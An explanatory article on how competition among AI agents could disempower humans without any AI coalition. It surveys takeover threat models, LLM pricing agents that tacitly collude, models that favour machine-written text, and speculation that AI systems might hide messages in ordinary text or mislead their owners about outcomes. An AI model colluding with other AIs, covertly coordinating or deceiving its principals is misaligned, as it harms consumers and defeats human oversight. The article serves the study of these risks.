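# Human disempowerment through competition among AI agents without any coalition

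## The argument that no anti-human bloc is needed

A line of writing that goes back to the nineteenth century argues that AI systems could take power from humans without combining against them. If each AI system, or each firm that runs on AI, separately outcompetes humans for work, resources and influence, humans lose ground. This argument responds to a common reassurance that rival companies and governments will build many AI systems with different goals, and that these systems will compete with one another rather than unite against people.

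Some thinkers hope that competition among AI systems could protect people. The writer and futurist David Brin (2026) argues that reciprocal competition, like that among lawyers, businesses and scientists, is the only method that has ever tamed human predators, and he thinks artificial minds might hold each other accountable in the same way. *The Polarity Problem*, by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, presents a thought experiment in which one in ten superintelligent AI systems shares humanity's values. If a single system defeats all the rest, there is a ninety percent chance that it does not share those values. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of it will side with humanity, and people may also find a place in alliances, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their preference for a world with many systems tentative, partly because a long war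 among the systems could kill people as bystanders.

Some critics answer that the AI systems would unite. In an online discussion of the economist Robin Hanson's *Why Not Wait on AI Risk?*, one commenter compared them to European colonisers, who ganged up on native peoples even while fighting each other. This reply fails if AI systems cannot find common cause. The competition argument avoids this weakness because it holds that people are not safe even if the systems stay divided. For example, if two rival robotaxi companies cut fares to take passengers from each other, human drivers lose their living to both, even though nobody at either company planned to harm them.

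### Agents, alignment and competition

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues tasks over many steps with little human direction, and that may buy, sell, hire or run a firm. A simple chatbot only answers questions, but an agent can take an instruction such as "find us a cheaper supplier", look up candidates, write to them, compare the offers and report back. In late 2026, agents write and test software, use websites, shop and do office work, and one agent can hand parts of a job to others. Companies keep releasing new ones, and CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) lists Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's dots among the recent assistants. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Gus Skorburg (2026) describes agents as having more capability than their users know what to do with, but reliability that lags far behind.

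Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it serves intend. An agent can be very well aligned with its owner and do nothing for anyone else. Competition is rivalry for something that not everyone can have, such as a customer, a contract or a plot of land. It doesn't require hostility, and the winner doesn't have to know that the loser exists.

### The five premises

Different writers put the argument in different ways. Written out as premises, it runs like this:

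1. AI agents come to do most tasks better or more cheaply than humans.
2. Firms, states and agents that keep humans in place lose ground to those that do not.
3. The gains do not flow back to humans in general.
4. Humans depend on resources that the competitors also want or damage.
5. Human institutions do not correct this in time.

Conclusion: the human share of work, wealth and influence shrinks, though no AI agent agreed with another to shrink it.

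Premises 1, 3 and 4 are empirical claims about what machines can do and at what price, who receives the income, and which things people and machines both need. Premises 2 and 5 are mainly about incentives, namely whether anyone who holds back is put at a disadvantage and whether governments have the motive and the time to step in.

The forecast about capability and cost (premise 1) has already come true in places. According to Skorburg's figures, by June 2026 the cars of the robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. But the premise is about most jobs, and this one job took Waymo over a decade, starting in marked-off suburbs of Phoenix with new roads and predictable sunshine. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which humans lose out gradually,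 points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled at agents that are brilliant but unreliable, people would keep a great deal of work checking and fixing what the agents do, and the rest of the argument would not follow.

There may also be a long period before humans compete with autonomous agents. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that humans will first compete with teams of humans and AI. Such a team could beat people who work unaided even if its output had drifted from what its human members would have chosen on their own. In that case, people would lose some control over their work before anyone lost a job.

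The claim about holdouts (premise 2) explains what drives the process. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks (2023) gives a hypothetical example of how this might happen in a company. At first, human overseers check the AI's output carefully. After months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks because they cost money. It then gives the AI larger and vaguer tasks. To carry them out, the AI gets access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Each step looks sensible to the people who take it. Companies and countries that refuse lose out to those that go along.

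Hendrycks presents this as a story, and it should not be treated as a measurement. The pressure on a firm that keeps its human staff depends on how much a human costs compared with an agent, and on whether the firm has real rivals. A water company with a legal monopoly could keep its human staff for decades. A rule that binds every firm in a market also removes much of the competitive disadvantage of complying, at least until a firm abroad undercuts them all.

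Most of the disagreement seems to be about where the gains go (premise 3). The first two premises are compatible with a world where wages collapse and people live very well on dividends, pensions or public transfers. If agents faithfully serve their owners, and nearly everyone is an owner, then fierce competition among agents produces a lot of wealth that people own. The premise could come true in two ways. Ownership may be narrow, in which case even perfectly aligned agents would enrich a few people and leave the rest of humanity with little. Or ownership may be broad but give owners little real control. Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, imagines investors who still hold shares in ever more profitable corporations and try to use the money to affect the world, while their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have succeeded. Christiano's scenario, unlike the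 narrow-ownership one, depends on misalignment.

Food, water, land and energy are the obvious candidates for the contested resources (premise 4). How bad the conclusion is depends on this premise. People's share of the world's wealth could fall while their consumption stays the same or grows, but if these resources are contested, a smaller share may leave people unable to afford or find things they need to survive.

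The remaining premise is that institutions fail (premise 5), and here the argument has to explain why people could no longer take back the authority they had delegated. People often delegate without losing authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could end or permanently sideline humanity, stresses that delegators normally keep ways to change the objectives, the rules and the person in charge. It counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. By that standard, people could be permanently disempowered even if they were numerous and prosperous. They could also hand over nearly all their work without being disempowered at all, as long as the means of taking it back still worked. Premises 1 to 4 therefore describe a decline, and premise 5 determines whether it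 lasts.

One reason correction might come late, according to Christiano, is that there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really will be getting richer for a while, and the forces that take control from them will look a lot like ordinary corporate lobbying. Some states may slow down sharply anyway, but he expects them to fall behind economically and militarily, which is premise 2 applied to countries instead of firms.

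### From Butler to Hendrycks

The novelist Samuel Butler published an early version of the idea in "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863. He treated the lever, the wedge and the pulley as primitive forms of mechanical life, and predicted that their descendants would gradually supersede people until humans were to machines what animals are to humans. But he expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would depend on people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce.

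It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant the idea. He developed it in his novel *Erewhon*, and in May 1872 he wrote to Charles Darwin that he had only wanted to show how one can defend an absurd proposition with a little ingenuity and distortion.

Hanson gave the idea a mathematical form in a growth model, which he first circulated in September 1998 as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* and later as *Economic growth given machine intelligence* (2001). In the model, machines complement human labour when they get better at the jobs they already do, because the remaining human jobs become more valuable. They substitute for human labour when they take over new jobs. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, so the complementary effect dominates and wages rise with computer productivity. As computers get cheaper, they spread to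 jobs where their advantage is slight. Hanson finds that once they do most jobs, substitution can dominate and wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Meanwhile, economic growth could speed up by a factor of ten or more.

In this model, cheap computers are enough to bring wages down, even though no machine wants anything from humans or coordinates with another machine. When a correspondent took the model to imply poverty for all, Hanson replied in October 1998 that he had not said that. His results were consistent with humans getting all of the consumption, and also with humans getting only as much per head as the machines. The model therefore gives a reason to expect wages to fall once premise 1 holds, but it leaves premise 3 open.

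Later writers shifted the focus from wages to control. Christiano's 2019 argument rests on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that matter. Trial and error can raise reported life satisfaction or reduce reported crime, and machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful. Actually helping someone live a good life or preventing crime is harder to optimise because nobody can measure success quickly. As measurable goals win out, human reasoning about what future to build loses influence over events. Christiano described this as what would happen if researchers failed to align AI systems with human intentions.

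In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch tells stories of automated firms that come to do without people. He attributes this outcome to competitive pressure to produce, and it hardly matters which company or system takes which step. If he is right, aligning or shutting down one particular system will not avert the outcome, since another can fill the same role. Hendrycks later argued that such competition would favour selfish AI agents through natural selection. This matters for Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, in which one system in ten sides with humanity. If those systems are also at a competitive disadvantage, their share will shrink.

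### Institutions that needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues published the fullest statement of the argument, *Gradual Disempowerment*, in January 2025. Its central claim is that economies, states and cultures have so far served people tolerably well because they needed people to function.

Kulveit and his co-authors extend the word "alignment" from AI systems to institutions, and distinguish two ways people keep an institution aligned with their interests. Some control is explicit, as when people vote or choose what to buy. The rest is implicit and easy to overlook, because it comes from the institution's dependence on human labour and thought. A firm that needs workers has to pay them. Their wages make them customers, so other firms have to offer things they want, which promotes human welfare even if nobody involved cares about it.

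Once AI can supply the labour and the thinking, people lose the implicit control that came from being needed, and their explicit control weakens too. People without incomes have little influence as consumers, and a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its voters. Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and that AI systems will pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did. Butler expected machines to be kind to people because they would need them, whereas Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens when machines do not need people.

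*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the conference version of the paper by Kulveit and his co-authors, argues that humans could lose influence without any coordinated bid for power by AI systems, and that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this. People may be unable to stop the process even if they notice it, because the tools for resisting in one area are under pressure from the others. Citizens might use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from replacing workers will spend part of that profit on shaping policy and public opinion, and success there brings more profit. The paper also argues that a complete and permanent loss of influence could end in extinction, since human flourishing uses a lot of the world's resources. It offers some proposals for slowing the process but says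 that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. By October 2026 the idea had reached a general audience through CBS News, where one researcher called it "a civilization-scale problem".

The historical claim is plausible, but the evidence cannot fully support it. Institutions also look after people whose labour they do not need, most clearly pensioners. Governments do not confiscate the savings of everyone over eighty. A defender of Kulveit's thesis can answer that pensioners vote and have working children, and that today's workers expect to grow old themselves, so the protection still depends on a population whose work matters. Both readings fit the historical record, because no large economy has yet run without human labour.

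## Separate competition, tacit coordination and coalition

A coalition here means a group of agents that act jointly under an agreement or understanding, where each member's gain depends on the others keeping to it. A price cartel is the standard example. If four cement firms agree to charge double, each earns more only while the other three keep to the agreement, and any of them could earn still more for a while by quietly undercutting the rest.

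The test that distinguishes a coalition from separate competition is whether each agent would act the same way if it expected nothing in return from the others. A cartel member would not. A firm can anticipate its rivals' actions without being in league with them. It may hurry to cut costs because it expects them to cut theirs next month, but they will not be doing so as a reward for anything it did. An agent needs no inner life to expect something in return in this sense. It does so if its behaviour would change once the others stopped responding to it.

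Suppose ten parcel firms each pay $6 to deliver a parcel with human staff and could pay $4 with AI agents. If the other nine keep their staff, the tenth can switch, charge less and take their customers. If the other nine have switched, the tenth must switch too or close. It switches either way, and it would prefer its rivals to keep their staff. This is separate competition, although the staff of all ten firms lose their jobs, perhaps in the same year, and it may well look like a plan to them.

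Failing the test does not prove that a coalition exists, because agents can also depend on each other's responses without communicating or agreeing. This is called tacit coordination, and its best-studied case is pricing.

### Pricing agents that keep prices high

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two pricing agents in a simulated market for 300 rounds. Both ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for its next turn. The agents could not message each other. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or that the rival was a machine.

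Each unit cost 1.00 to make. Under ordinary competition the price would be 1.47 (the Nash price, at which neither seller gains in a single round by changing its own price), while a monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.92. The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices were above the competitive level with both. The price averaged about 1.69 with instructions noting that undercutting a rival sells more. Prices were substantially higher, and sometimes above the monopoly price, with instructions that emphasized profit instead. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the profit version with the newer GPT-5.2, and the price averaged 1.79.

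To find out what kept prices up, the researchers rewound the original runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 trials, the agents charged 0.039 more on average than in the original runs. The effect is small, and the change also erased some of the agents' other notes, but it suggests that the agents kept prices up partly because they expected retaliation.

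Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, built a four-firm version of the market that shows how much profit an agent gives up by holding its price. If all four firms charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20 per round. If one firm drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, it earns 0.34 and each of the others earns 0.08. A profit-maximising agent that expected no response would cut its price to 1.50.

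Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers and measured collusion as a fraction:

(actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across 20 runs per market, this came to 79 percent when all four firms used Anthropic's Claude, 72 percent with Google's Gemini and 24 percent with DeepSeek. Markets run entirely by OpenAI's GPT scored below zero because their prices rose so high that customers left. Mixing the models did not reliably lower the figure. Two Gemini firms and two Claude firms together reached 92 percent. A market with one firm of each kind fell to 2 percent, although the evidence for that drop is weaker after accounting for the number of comparisons Lee made.

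Lee found that after the first 30 rounds, the Gemini and Claude agents cut their prices in response to a new undercut only about one time in five, which makes their behaviour harder to classify. An agent that has stopped adjusting would charge the same whatever its rivals did, so its high price would count as separate behaviour. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, report a similar dispute about older pricing algorithms, which may have kept prices high because they had not tried enough alternatives. Anticipated retaliation and inertia probably both contributed to the laboratory results.

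Assad and colleagues (2024), whose work Lee summarises, also found evidence in a real market, German petrol stations. Where two stations shared a local market, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

Agents that can talk may go further. Fish and colleagues point to a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and formed a coalition, using them to collude. At the other extreme, *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso on shopping platforms and sellers that separately learn to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping assistants. Their strategies reinforce each other and harm consumers without any explicit agreement.

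### A shared taste for machine-written text

AI systems can also disadvantage people through their choices. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, showed language models two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which item they would pick. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models took turns as writer and chooser, and they saw each pair in both orders. People also chose between the human texts and those by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table shows how often each group picked the item that a model had described.

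| Item | GPT-4 text: models | GPT-4 text: people | GPT-3.5 text: models | GPT-3.5 text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The human comparison used only 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, and none of them was a real shopper. They also chose GPT-4's papers and films more often than not, so some of the models' preference may reflect better writing. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) respond to critics in *Reply to Yu et al* that they count only the excess over the human preference as bias. They agree that the test should be repeated with larger and more varied groups of people. The small sample alone is unlikely to explain the 53-point gap for products, but the gaps for films could easily be noise. All the models tested are also now old.

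*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found a similar pattern. The study took 2,245 human-written résumés and had language models write their own versions. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés.

None of this counts as a coalition. A shopping assistant that picks the toaster with the better description gets nothing in return from the model that wrote the description, and it would pick the same toaster if that model no longer existed. Human sellers lose sales even though nobody planned to exclude them.

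Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found in Laurito's data that models favoured their own text over other models' text by about 2 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The analysis would very probably have detected a difference of 5 points. The results for hiring are more mixed. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 preferred résumés it had written to those written by other models, while GPT-4o showed no consistent preference of this kind.

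In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had nine models score cover letters written by eleven models. The scorers largely agreed on which models wrote the best letters, but agreed much less when they could also see the applicant's CV. Some also favoured their own letters. The researchers traced both patterns to features of style, such as readability and closeness to the job advertisement. The study included no letters written by people, so it can't show how those would have scored.

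If AI assistants share this bias, competition between AI companies does little to protect human writers, because a rival assistant is likely to make the same choice. Other remedies look more promising. Xu and colleagues reduced the bias against human-written résumés by 17 to 63 percent, either by telling the model to ignore who wrote the text or by adding the votes of smaller models. People can also pay for an AI writing assistant, a cost that Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax".

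### Copies of one model

Many firms may hand their decisions to copies of the same model, and the copies will often decide alike. In Lee's experiment, all 220 Gemini agents opened at a price of 3.00, and all 220 Claude agents at 2.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price then stayed at 3.00. This was so far above the monopoly level that each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned under ordinary competition, and a cartel with such poor returns would not last long. The Gemini agents chose the same opening price because they were the same model with the same empty sales history, and each would have opened at 3.00 against any rival. If copies of one model advised all ten parcel firms, all ten might replace their staff in the same week for the same reason.

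Copies are harder to classify when they can recognise each other. Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents might read one another's source code, and that this can allow cooperation even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each side normally does better by betraying the other. For example, a program could cooperate with exact copies of itself and betray everyone else. The copies would form a coalition even if they never exchanged a message, because each one's cooperation depends on what it gets in return.

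The test wrongly clears copies that share one goal and don't care which of them achieves it, because they would help each other and expect nothing back. It makes more sense to treat such copies as a single agent in many places, and to apply the test to that agent and its rivals.

### Rival colonisers and the case for an alliance

The comparison with European colonisers, raised in the discussion of Hanson's essay, covers both patterns. The colonial powers acted as a coalition at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where they agreed on rules for claiming African territory without any African government taking part. Eight powers also formed a coalition in 1900, when they sent a joint force to put down the Boxer uprising in China.

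In North America, by contrast, Britain and France fought each other from 1754 to 1763, and both had Native allies. They had no bargain over land, since France was trying to stop Britain from taking it. Mohawk fighters sided with Britain in that war and again in the American Revolution, yet by 1800 the Mohawk had lost nearly all their land in New York. The rivalry gave some Native nations real bargaining power for decades, because both empires wanted their help, but much of that power disappeared when France withdrew. Division between the empires therefore protected Native nations only while the empires needed them. The analogy is limited because armies did much of the dispossessing, while the competition argument is about markets.

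Some writers think AI systems with conflicting goals would form an alliance. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay, imagines a tribe that tries to play two hostile industrial nations against each other. The nations talk to each other far more often than to the tribe. They discover the scheme, offer each other better terms than the tribe can, and cut it out of the deal. The essay adds that superintelligent systems might hide messages in ordinary text, or predict each other well enough to strike bargains without communicating. They might also build a joint successor that serves all their goals. A reader objected that partly aligned systems could instead rally around humanity, as the Allies rallied around democracy in the Second World War, and leave the misaligned ones to form their own bloc.

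The point about communication is persuasive if AI systems come to negotiate much faster than people can follow. The bargains without communication are more speculative. But the competition argument doesn't depend on either, since it applies even if the systems stay divided. A hostile alliance would be an additional danger. Even a bloc friendly to humanity would not save the parcel workers' jobs unless it also restrained the firms.

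### What breaking up a coalition would change

Competition law can break up a cartel, but as Lee notes, it generally requires an agreement, and pricing agents that coordinate tacitly have none. Fish and colleagues add that the merchants using these agents may all be acting in good faith. A regulator could still try to disrupt the coordination, for instance by limiting the agents' access to each other's prices or restricting how firms instruct them, and prices would fall if this worked.

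The same powers would not save the parcel workers' jobs. A regulator could forbid the ten firms to communicate, make them buy from different AI companies and split each of them in two. There would then be twenty firms, each still choosing between human staff at $6 and AI at $4, and probably under more pressure to switch. Safety plans that rely on AI systems being divided also fail to address harm from competition. A pledge by all the firms to keep their human staff, which would be a coalition by the test above, could save the jobs, but each firm would keep its word only if the others did, and customers would pay the extra $2.

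## When the human share shrinks, and what a smaller share means

When ten parcel firms replace their staff with AI agents, the staff lose their wages and everyone who sends a parcel saves money. Whether humans as a whole have lost ground depends on which of three things one measures: their relative share (the fraction of all wealth that they hold), their absolute level (what they can consume), or their control (their ability to steer the economy and the state, including by reversing earlier decisions).

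### Three losses that can come apart

On an imaginary island, people own 90 percent of the wealth, AI-run firms own the rest, and an elected council makes the rules. The firms build a busy port. Ten years later, the human share of the wealth has fallen to 60 percent, but the island is so much richer that every household lives better than before, and the council can still tax the port or close it.

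Now suppose that there is no port, and a hurricane destroys half of everything, whoever owns it. People still own 90 percent of what is left and still elect the council, but their standard of living has dropped. Or suppose that there is no hurricane either, but the council signs its powers over to an AI system under a contract with no exit clause. The system governs well, and wealth and living standards stay as they were, but the islanders have lost control because they have no way to get something different if they later want it.

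In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues divide disempowerment differently, into relative and absolute forms. In relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy in absolute terms while their economic influence and their part in decisions shrink. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Both forms include some loss of control. One of the paper's images of absolute disempowerment is cattle on an industrial farm, which live inside systems they neither understand nor influence. But the cattle have food and shelter, so they lack control rather than necessities.

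Kulveit and colleagues also give an example of people who have gained in one respect but remain weak in another. Many Indigenous peoples in North America now use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art, spread cultural knowledge and strengthen ties between tribes. Their cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever, but they remain marginal within the states around them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a smaller human share would be bad in itself. Even if nobody's quality of life fell, humanity would lose the ability to direct most resources towards goals it chooses, which they consider an enormous loss of potential. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live may not be persuaded by this, but still has a reason to watch the share, because people have to bid against richer rivals for anything in fixed supply.

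*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) builds this kind of rivalry into an economic model. When AI replaces human labour in the model, each person's portion of the AI labour depends on their wealth relative to everyone else's, and a parameter, λ, sets how strongly. At λ = 0 everyone gets the same amount, and at high values a small lead in wealth brings a much larger portion. The rivals here are people, and the total supply of labour is fixed. That assumption is doubtful for software, which anyone with enough chips can copy, but more reasonable for land.

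The link between people's share of wealth and their control is looser. A government can tax and regulate a company without owning any of it, so people could keep control with a modest share. They could also lose control while owning nearly everything, as the islanders did.

### How fast the share falls

Let s be the human share of total wealth, and let g_h and g_a be the growth rates of human-held and AI-held wealth. Then the share changes at the rate

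ds/dt = s(1 − s)(g_h − g_a)

This follows from differentiating the human share, defined as human wealth divided by the sum of human and AI wealth. The last bracket sets the direction, so the human share falls whenever AI-held wealth grows faster than human wealth, even if both are growing fast. The term s(1 − s) affects the speed and is largest when each side holds half. It is close to zero when one side holds nearly everything, so a decline that starts from near-total human ownership looks trivial for a long time.

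AI-held wealth here means wealth that no human can spend. A company that AI agents run for a human owner, like those described in *How to Count AIs* (2026), would count as human-held, at least formally.

Suppose humans hold 99 units of wealth and AIs hold 1, and human wealth grows by 5 percent a year while AI wealth grows by 15 percent. The table compares later years with the start. Its last column shows how much land a typical human fortune could buy if people kept it in assets other than land and the price of land rose as fast as total wealth.

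| Year | Human share | Human wealth | Total wealth | Land a fortune buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 25 | 91% | 3.4× | 3.7× | 0.92× |
| 50 | 51% | 11× | 22× | 0.52× |
| 75 | 10% | 39× | 395× | 0.10× |
| 100 | 1% | 130× | 12,000× | 0.01× |

The two holdings are equal after about 50 years, when human wealth has grown about 12-fold and total wealth about 23-fold. A family that started with $100,000 in shares then has nearly $1.2 million. If manufactured goods cost what they used to, the family can buy almost twelve times as many. But a plot of land that once cost $100,000 now costs about $2.3 million, so the family can afford only half of it, while a family that owned the plot from the start and kept it still has it all.

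In this example, the amount of land a fortune can buy falls exactly in proportion to the human share. Whether people are worse off therefore depends on what they need to buy and whether they already own the things that are getting scarce. The share falls slowly at first, by about one and a half percentage points in the first decade, but by about 22 points in the decade around the crossover.

A ten-point gap that lasts fifty years is a strong assumption. A small firm can grow very fast by taking customers from larger ones, but this gets harder as it takes over most of the market. Trade also tends to make a fast grower's trading partners richer. Still, large shifts do happen. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. Its share fell again as other countries copied its machines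 and methods, which took them decades.

The essay by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, also considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. This would favour whoever is already biggest. With a starting split of 99 to 1, that would be people, as long as they traded and shared technology enough to count as one economy.

### Copying whoever grows fastest

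The later rows of the table require more than a single mistake. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an online essay, illustrates this with an investor who has $100 and accidentally gives half of it to a rival firm. The mistake alone loses the investor only that half. But if the rival then triples its money every year while the investor only doubles theirs, the rival ends up with nearly all the wealth. The outcome therefore depends on whether anything keeps the two growth rates equal.

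Paul Christiano's answer is that people could copy whatever the AI does. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers a world where an unaligned AI controls 1 percent of resources and humans control 99 percent. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each with 1 percent, and each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, then each should expect to end up with as much as the AI. Humans together should therefore expect to keep 99 percent. In the equation, copying makes g_h equal to g_a, so the human share stays constant.

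The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has a matching strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence", meaning influence its holders can decide later how to use. For example, an aligned AI would run the same kind of business as its unaligned rival and pay the profits to a human. The name comes from a type of proof in game theory, which shows that the second player in certain games cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could use the same winning method.

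The symmetry argument comes from the researcher Jessica Taylor, whose theorems cover a narrow set of games. Christiano admits that no clean argument supports the assumption for the real world, and treats it as a plausible default. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes two simple ways the assumption can fail. People may be unable to see or understand what the AI is doing, as when a hedge fund hides its methods. Or they may understand it but be unable to copy it, as when a human Go player knows that the program AlphaGo searches through huge numbers of moves but can't search through that many.

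Christiano lists eleven possible failures and thinks alignment matters most. If people can build capable AI but cannot align it, "build a very capable AI" is a good strategy only for someone who happens to share the AI's goals. He sees a similar but smaller problem with institutions. If large organisations work best when they chase short-term targets, a society could pursue those targets whatever its members value.

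Other failures arise because people are easier to hurt or mislead than software. An AI that needs no food or clean air can threaten to release a plague or wreck an ecosystem. If an aligned AI's goal is whatever its owner wants, a rival can defeat it by changing the owner's mind. Some ideas may also spread more easily than others, so people with simple values could win converts by methods that people with subtler values cannot copy. Values also drift from one generation to the next, although this worries Christiano less. Machines are vulnerable too, because they depend on complicated infrastructure that may be easy to damage.

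A minority can also gain by taking risks that the majority won't. Christiano imagines agents with 1 percent of the resources threatening to destroy the world unless they get half. The holders of the other 99 percent cannot usefully make the same threat, because they want the world to survive. He also worries that AI systems with clearly defined goals could form a coalition, agreeing on a compromise between those goals and acting as a very efficient bloc, while humans failed to form 99 other such blocs.

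In the failure that best fits the competition argument, AI gains influence without threats or a bloc, because people want things besides influence over the distant future. Christiano says that if the AI puts everything it has into gaining influence and humans put in only a tenth of what they have, it would not be surprising if the AI ended up with 10 percent of the influence instead of 1 percent.

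The table's growth rates could arise even if people and AI agents invest equally well. For example, both might earn 15 percent a year. If the agents reinvest all of it while people spend an amount equal to 10 percent of their wealth each year on living well, human wealth grows by only 5 percent a year, and the human share halves in about fifty years.

Christiano calls this a one-time advantage for the AI. That is right if people set part of their wealth aside for the long run and never spend from it, but if they spend from all of it every year, their share keeps falling. They could stop the decline by saving more, which would be fairly easy once they were ten times richer. He adds that a majority could tax savers to regain its lost share. Such a tax requires control, which is one reason not to judge people's position by their share alone.

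Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough to act on while looking for ways it might fail. He also points out that a large majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it.

### Owners who make mistakes

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI risk, replied to Christiano that an aligned AI may do worse because of the person it serves. People misjudge plans and cannot follow very complex ones. A corrigible AI, one that respects its user's wishes and accepts correction, will also defer to some of the user's mistakes. An unaligned AI has no user to hold it back and can exploit the errors of people who rely on aligned systems.

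Christiano answered that he imagined a user asking the AI to make money and ensure that the user stayed in control of it, or just to acquire influence that the user could use later, rather than giving an order like "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". The AI would work out how to do this, using everything an unaligned AI would know about which resources are useful. Wei Dai objected that Christiano's earlier essays had described much narrower requests, and other readers also found the exchange confusing. Christiano did share a related worry, that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

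His reply makes it more plausible that humans could keep their share, but it depends heavily on owners trusting their AIs. An owner who insists on understanding every step will probably fall behind. One who tells an AI to go and get influence may keep up, but has to rely on the AI's explanation of what it did and its promise to hand the influence over. That reliance is safe if alignment is fully solved, but if it is only mostly solved, the owner could end up rich only on paper, like the misled investors in Christiano's *What failure looks like*.

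Wei Dai later questioned the game theory as well. Christiano's symmetry argument assumes that whatever one side loses, the other gains. *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* describes a game where that assumption is false. Two parties, A and B, are in a race that at most one can win. B values its own victory at 3 and any other outcome at 0. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2, and both losing at 0.

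A moves first. It can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance that both lose. If A passes, B has the same options and odds. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

When B's turn comes, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so B presses. A can work this out in advance, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Both sides have the same button and the same skill, but A gives up because it minds the risk that both lose. The result depends on the numbers, and if the button gave a 70 percent chance of winning, A would do better to press it. But the game shows that a more cautious party can lose to an equally able rival.

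The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the total is roughly fixed once people have solved alignment, at least for anyone who cares mainly about resources over the very long run. He allowed for some exceptions.

### Races that agreement can fix, and values that are a handicap

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard, for example, the guard's labour serves the parents' values. Carlsmith thinks biological humans will eventually be uncompetitive at almost every kind of labour, but human values could still compete if capable AI systems worked on their behalf. He then asks what could go wrong even if the AI systems were perfectly aligned.

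One possibility is a race that leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. In an arms race, both countries would prefer smaller arsenals, but each builds more because the other does. A model in the discussion of Wei Dai's game shows how much such a race can waste. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some of its resources on getting there, and the second galaxy is divided in proportion to what each has burned. If c_A and c_B are the amounts burned, player A ends up with

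0.5 − c_A + c_A / (c_A + c_B)

Given what the other is doing, each player does best by burning 0.25, half of what it started with. They split the second galaxy evenly and finish with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to split it without racing, each would have had 1. Their shares are still equal, so the race reduces only the absolute amount each one has.

Greenblatt doubts that a real race into space would waste this much. He tentatively thinks a tiny fraction of available resources would be enough to launch an enormous number of probes at close to maximum speed, so using more would gain little. However much is wasted, everyone in such a race has a reason to want an agreement. Carlsmith hopes that better technology will make agreements easier to reach and enforce.

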